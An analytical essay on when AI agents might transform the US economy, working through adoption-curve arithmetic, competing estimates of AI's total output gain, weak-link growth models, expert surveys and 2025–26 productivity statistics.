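Forecasters differ by decades on when AI will transform the economy, partly because they mean different things by "transform." Ten years of 10 percent annual growth, the bottom of Amodei's range, would make an economy 2.1 times as large as ten years of 2 percent growth would. A much lower standard is one extra percentage point of growth a year for a decade, which leaves output about a tenth higher. The United States roughly met that standard between 1995 and 2004, but it has never sustained 10 percent growth in peacetime for close to a decade.

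Surveys of AI researchers have a similar problem. Sarma and colleagues report that changing the wording of a question can move the median date by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, the median date for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116, and a date that shifts 48 years in one year isn't a reliable forecast. Sarma and colleagues also found wide disagreement among people who used the same definitions and data, so agreeing on a threshold would narrow the gap but not close it.

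### From adoption to growth

Suppose agents eventually raise the economy's output by a percentage *G*, and their use follows an S-curve that takes *T* years to climb from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. If output rises in step with use, growth gets its largest boost at the halfway point, when use is climbing fastest. On an S-curve with speed *r*, use climbs at that point by *r*/4 of its ceiling per year, and the climb from 10 to 90 percent takes 4.39/*r* years. Together these give

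peak boost to annual growth ≈ 1.1 × *G* / *T*

With a *G* of 15 percent, the peak boost is 2.4 percentage points if *T* is 7 years, 1.1 points if it is 15 and 0.5 points if it is 30. Computers at work took about 26 years to make the same climb and smartphones about 13, which would give peak boosts of 0.6 and 1.3 points. The formula measures the boost against output before agents arrived, so it somewhat overstates the growth rate when *G* is large.

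The peak lasts only about a year. Over the ten years of fastest growth, agents would raise output by about 14 percent if *T* is 7, which is well above the lower standard. They would raise it by 9 percent if *T* is 15, just below the standard, and by 5 percent if *T* is 30. If *G* is 15 percent, the economy can't grow 10 percent a year for a decade at any value of *T*, because output would have to more than double.

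If agents reach a tenth of their eventual use at the start of 2027, the peak comes in 2030, 2034 or 2042, depending on *T*. The 2027 date is a guess, but a reasonable one, since few workers had handed over most of any kind of task by mid-2026.

Complementary investment adds a delay. If every firm needs five years to make that investment after it starts using agents, the peaks move to 2035, 2039 and 2047 and stay the same size. If some firms need longer than others, the peak is also lower. Suppose *T* is 7 years, and half the firms need two years while the other half need eight. The average is still five, but the largest boost falls from 2.4 points to 1.3 because the two groups' gains arrive at different times. The J-curve would make measured growth look even weaker at first.

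### How large the final gain could be

Economists disagree even more about *G* than about *T*. In a 2024 paper, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated the gain over ten years by multiplying four numbers. AI could help with 19.9 percent of tasks, weighted by their value, and 23 percent of those would be worth automating within the decade. AI would cut the labor cost of such a task by 27 percent, and labor made up 57 percent of costs. The product is 0.7 percent, or about 0.07 points a year, which *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes as the most skeptical view. GDP would rise a little more, because firms would also invest more. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes his GDP estimate as 0.93 to 1.16 percent over ten years, or up to 1.56 percent with an investment boom.

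Acemoglu's adoption figure now looks low. He expected AI to take on about 4.6 percent of tasks by the mid-2030s (23 percent of the 19.9 percent exposed to it), but by 2026 American workers were already using generative AI in more than 5 percent of their hours. The comparison is loose, because workers can use a chatbot for a task without automating it. His estimate of 27 percent savings in labor costs came from experiments with early chatbots, which could not carry out a job on their own.

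*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same method and gets about 20 percent. It keeps the 19.9 and 57 percent, and two changes explain the whole gap. It assumes that all the tasks are worth automating, and it replaces the 27 percent saving with a 175 percent rise in productivity, projected from experiments in which people did consulting, data analysis and management tasks with AI. But a 175 percent rise means producing 2.75 times as much per hour, which cuts the labor cost of a task by 64 percent. With that saving in the formula, the gain is about 7 percent.

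Other estimates fall in between. Karger and colleagues cite economists at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, who estimated in 2025 that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labor productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it. That would add up to between 4 and 14 percent. The bank Goldman Sachs put the boost at 1.5 points a year in 2023, according to a survey of estimates in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), or about 16 percent over a decade. This table gives the peak boost to annual growth, in percentage points, for gains across that range:

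| Final gain in output (*G*) | *T* = 7 years | *T* = 15 years | *T* = 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.2 | 0.1 | Under 0.1 |
| 4 percent | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 15 percent | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 percent | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The estimates cover ten years, so the final gain could be larger if adoption takes longer than that. But if Acemoglu is right that *G* is small, agents would have no noticeable effect on the national statistics, however quickly they spread.

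### Weak links

All these estimates treat the gain from each task as something to add up. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, instead treat tasks as weak links that can hold one another back, as Demirer and colleagues did for software. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, close to the 0.25 in that study. If AI did a set of tasks for free and in unlimited amounts, and those tasks made up a share *s* of the economy, output would grow by a factor of

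(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

where *σ* is the elasticity. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. Unlimited free software would therefore raise GDP by less than 1 percent, or by 2 percent if *σ* were 0.5. That sounds absurdly small, but the 2 percent covers only what software does now. If agents let software take over claims handling or bookkeeping, those tasks belong in *s* too.

Jones and Tonetti's more ambitious case has AI doing all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, output rises by about 18 percent, but at 0.5 it rises by 50 percent and at 0.75 it more than triples.

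The 18 percent also assumes that the output of all other tasks stays the same, which means the people whose work AI took over produce nothing. If they moved into the remaining tasks and were as productive there as everyone else, those tasks would have 50 percent more resources, and total output would rise by nearly 80 percent. With a *T* of 7 years, that would add almost 9 percentage points to growth in the peak year, enough for growth to briefly reach Amodei's 10 percent. With a *T* of 15, it would add about 4. Accountants cannot all become nurses and electricians within a few years, so the gain would probably stay well below 80 percent for a long time. Its size depends as much on how many people find other productive work as on how good the AI is.

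### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI professionals, 38 forecasters with strong track records and several hundred members of the public about the US economy. The median economist expected GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year both in 2025–29 and in 2045–49, against 2.4 percent over the five years to 2025. The economists forecast this even though, on average, they gave a 61 percent chance that AI would make moderate or rapid progress by 2030. They gave a 14 percent chance to rapid progress, which meant that AI would outperform people at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them.

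Even if that happened, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent by the late 2040s, while AI professionals expected 5.3 percent. Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by pointing to the slow and uneven spread of earlier technologies such as electricity, cars and personal computers. The researchers found that the disagreement was mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. Amodei disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor over much the same question.

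The survey has two weaknesses. Its final sample included only 121 of the 4,866 experts contacted, though weighting the economists by experience and region made little difference to the results. It also closed in February 2026, before OpenAI's customers began using agents in large numbers.

Jones and Tonetti get similar numbers from a model in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas speed up automation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace relative to people, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. In that case, the model's income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so the model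 stops being useful at that point.

In this fast case, growth is already 4.2 percent at the start of the simulation, well above actual US growth so far. The historical case also has a weakness, because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's research tool to find out when machines took over each task. If automation had gone half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the estimated minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They call the paper preliminary and have changed its numbers more than once. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, took a gain of 4 percent by 2040 from an earlier version.

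### The case for explosive growth

Researchers who expect far faster growth usually start from the fact that the number of workers does not rise with output. A country can build more factories as it gets richer, but each new factory needs staff. If AI could do every job, including research and building more AI, extra output could be invested in computers and robots that would do the work of extra workers and produce still more output.

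Replacing workers is not enough by itself, as simple arithmetic shows. If machines are the only input and each produces a fixed amount, output grows as fast as the stock of machines:

growth = (share of output invested / value of machines per unit of yearly output) − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti assume that the United States invests 20 percent of its output, holds capital worth 2.5 years of output and loses 5 percent of that capital to wear each year. Growth is then 20 / 2.5 − 5, or 3 percent. To reach 30 percent with the same investment, machines would have to cost only 0.57 years of the output they produce. So the explosive case requires machines that replace people and are very cheap, and it relies on AI research to keep making them cheaper.

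In a 2024 review of the arguments, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI that can broadly replace human labor is developed. They listed regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of controlling AI among the possible obstacles. Jones and Tonetti's weak-links argument is a strong objection, since growth slows to the pace of the remaining human tasks if any of them are essential. Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the large gains must wait until machines do the vast majority of the weak-link tasks. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through the tasks fast enough. Bayesian Investor, who had heard Jones speak, expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes, and predicted growth of at least 30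 percent by 2040 in the July 2026 blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth*.

Whether a forecast includes a transformation depends on the standard:

| Forecast | One extra point of annual growth | Growth of 10 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Not within ten years | Not within ten years |
| Economists, all things considered (Karger and colleagues) | Not by 2050 | Not by 2050 |
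| Economists, if AI advances rapidly (Karger and colleagues) | By 2050 | Not by 2050 |
| AI professionals, if AI advances rapidly (Karger and colleagues) | By 2030 | Not by 2050 |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace | After 2075 | After 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, pace of the computer industry | From the start | Soon after 2040 |
| Bayesian Investor | Before 2040 | Before 2040 |

AI researchers more often predict when AI will gain particular abilities. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, posted on 13 November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away, and AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. In a debate that Patel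 published two weeks later, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He saw about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Someone could accept Patel's date and still think Erdil's is about right, because Patel's is for an ability and Erdil's is for its use throughout the economy. Suppose AI can do any expert's work in 2030, and its use then climbs from 10 to 90 percent in seven years, reaching 90 percent in 2037. Economic growth would peak in 2033, or in 2038 if firms need five years to reorganize.

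### US productivity in 2025 and 2026

US labor productivity outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. This was the highest rate since 2020, up from 2.1 percent in the second quarter. An annual rate assumes that a quarter's growth continues for a year, so output per hour actually rose by about 1.2 percent in the three months. The bureau's first estimate was 3.6 percent (*Productivity News Releases*), and the revision came almost entirely from higher output, as hours worked hardly changed. Mutikani (2026) reported for Reuters that the government had also raised its estimate of GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, and that quarterly productivity figures are volatile.

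Longer periods are more informative. Productivity in the third quarter was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. Output per hour is now about 5 percent higher than it would have been at the old rate. But the average since 1947 is 2.2 percent, so recent growth looks fast mainly in comparison with the weak years before it.

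The timing of recent productivity growth does not suggest that agents caused it. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that labor productivity grew 3.0 percent in 2024 and 2.2 percent in 2025, the year companies began selling agents widely. TFP growth fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent between the two years. Extra capital per hour contributed 0.9 points to labor productivity growth in 2025, and a more skilled workforce contributed 0.4. The slowdown could be the early part of a J-curve, or agents may have done very little.

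One official measure, output per hour at nonfinancial corporations, looks much stronger. It was 5.0 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Large companies use AI the most, so this could be an early gain from AI. But statisticians calculate this figure from companies' costs and profits, and profits per unit of output rose by 18.7 percent over the year. Profit estimates often change later, so the figure would be more convincing if it held up after a year or two of revisions.

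Statisticians may also be undercounting hours. According to The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026*, businesses include unauthorized immigrants in the headcounts they report to BLS, but the state insurance records that BLS later uses to correct those counts leave them out. If the corrections removed 1 percent of hours actually worked over two years, productivity growth would be overstated by half a point a year. Hiring was also weak in the third quarter, when employers added an average of 63,000 jobs a month while output grew quickly. AI may have let them manage with few new hires, or they may have been cautious and asked existing staff to do more, which they can't do indefinitely.

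### Which industries gained

TFP figures for single industries help separate these explanations, because miscounted hours and better ways of working would affect industries differently. In 2025, TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries, led by wholesale trade, according to a summary of the BLS release by Targeted News Service. In 2024, it rose in 13 of 21, led by retail trade and farming, according to BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025). So far, the pickup is much narrower than the surge of the 1920s, which reached 13 of 14 industry groups.

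The industries behind the pickup include wholesale, retail and farming, which are not the heaviest users of AI. Professional and technical services, which include law, accounting and software design, are a better match. They account for about 0.2 of the 0.3 percentage points by which TFP's yearly contribution to growth rose from 2007–19 to 2019–24. But most of 2019–24 came before chatbots were common at work, and all of it came before Codex.

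The clearest sign of AI's effect on productivity is in the information sector, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centers. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy. Output per worker in the sector has grown by 7.7 percent a year since 2010, so only the 6 points above that trend need a new explanation.

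The information sector employs 1.8 percent of American workers, but each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so the sector makes up roughly 7 percent of the economy. Six extra points of growth there add about 0.4 points to national growth. That would be a sizable effect for a technology this new. However, the sector sells AI as well as using it. A data center that rents out more computing power raises the sector's output even if its customers gain nothing. Computer makers' own gains lifted the national figures in a similar way in the late 1990s.

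In the example with a *G* of 15 percent, a *T* of 7 years and no lag, agents would add 0.8 points a year to growth once they reached a tenth of their eventual use. The latest yearly figure for productivity growth is only 0.1 points above the average since 2019, which counts somewhat against that path. It is almost no evidence about the paths with a *T* of 15 or 30 years, because they would add only 0.4 or 0.2 points at this stage and productivity growth can easily vary by a full point from year to year for other reasons. If that variation is random, the gain from agents would stand out clearly around 2029 with a *T* of 7 years, around 2034 with a *T* of 15 and not until the late 2040s with a *T* of 30. A five-year lag would add five years to each date.
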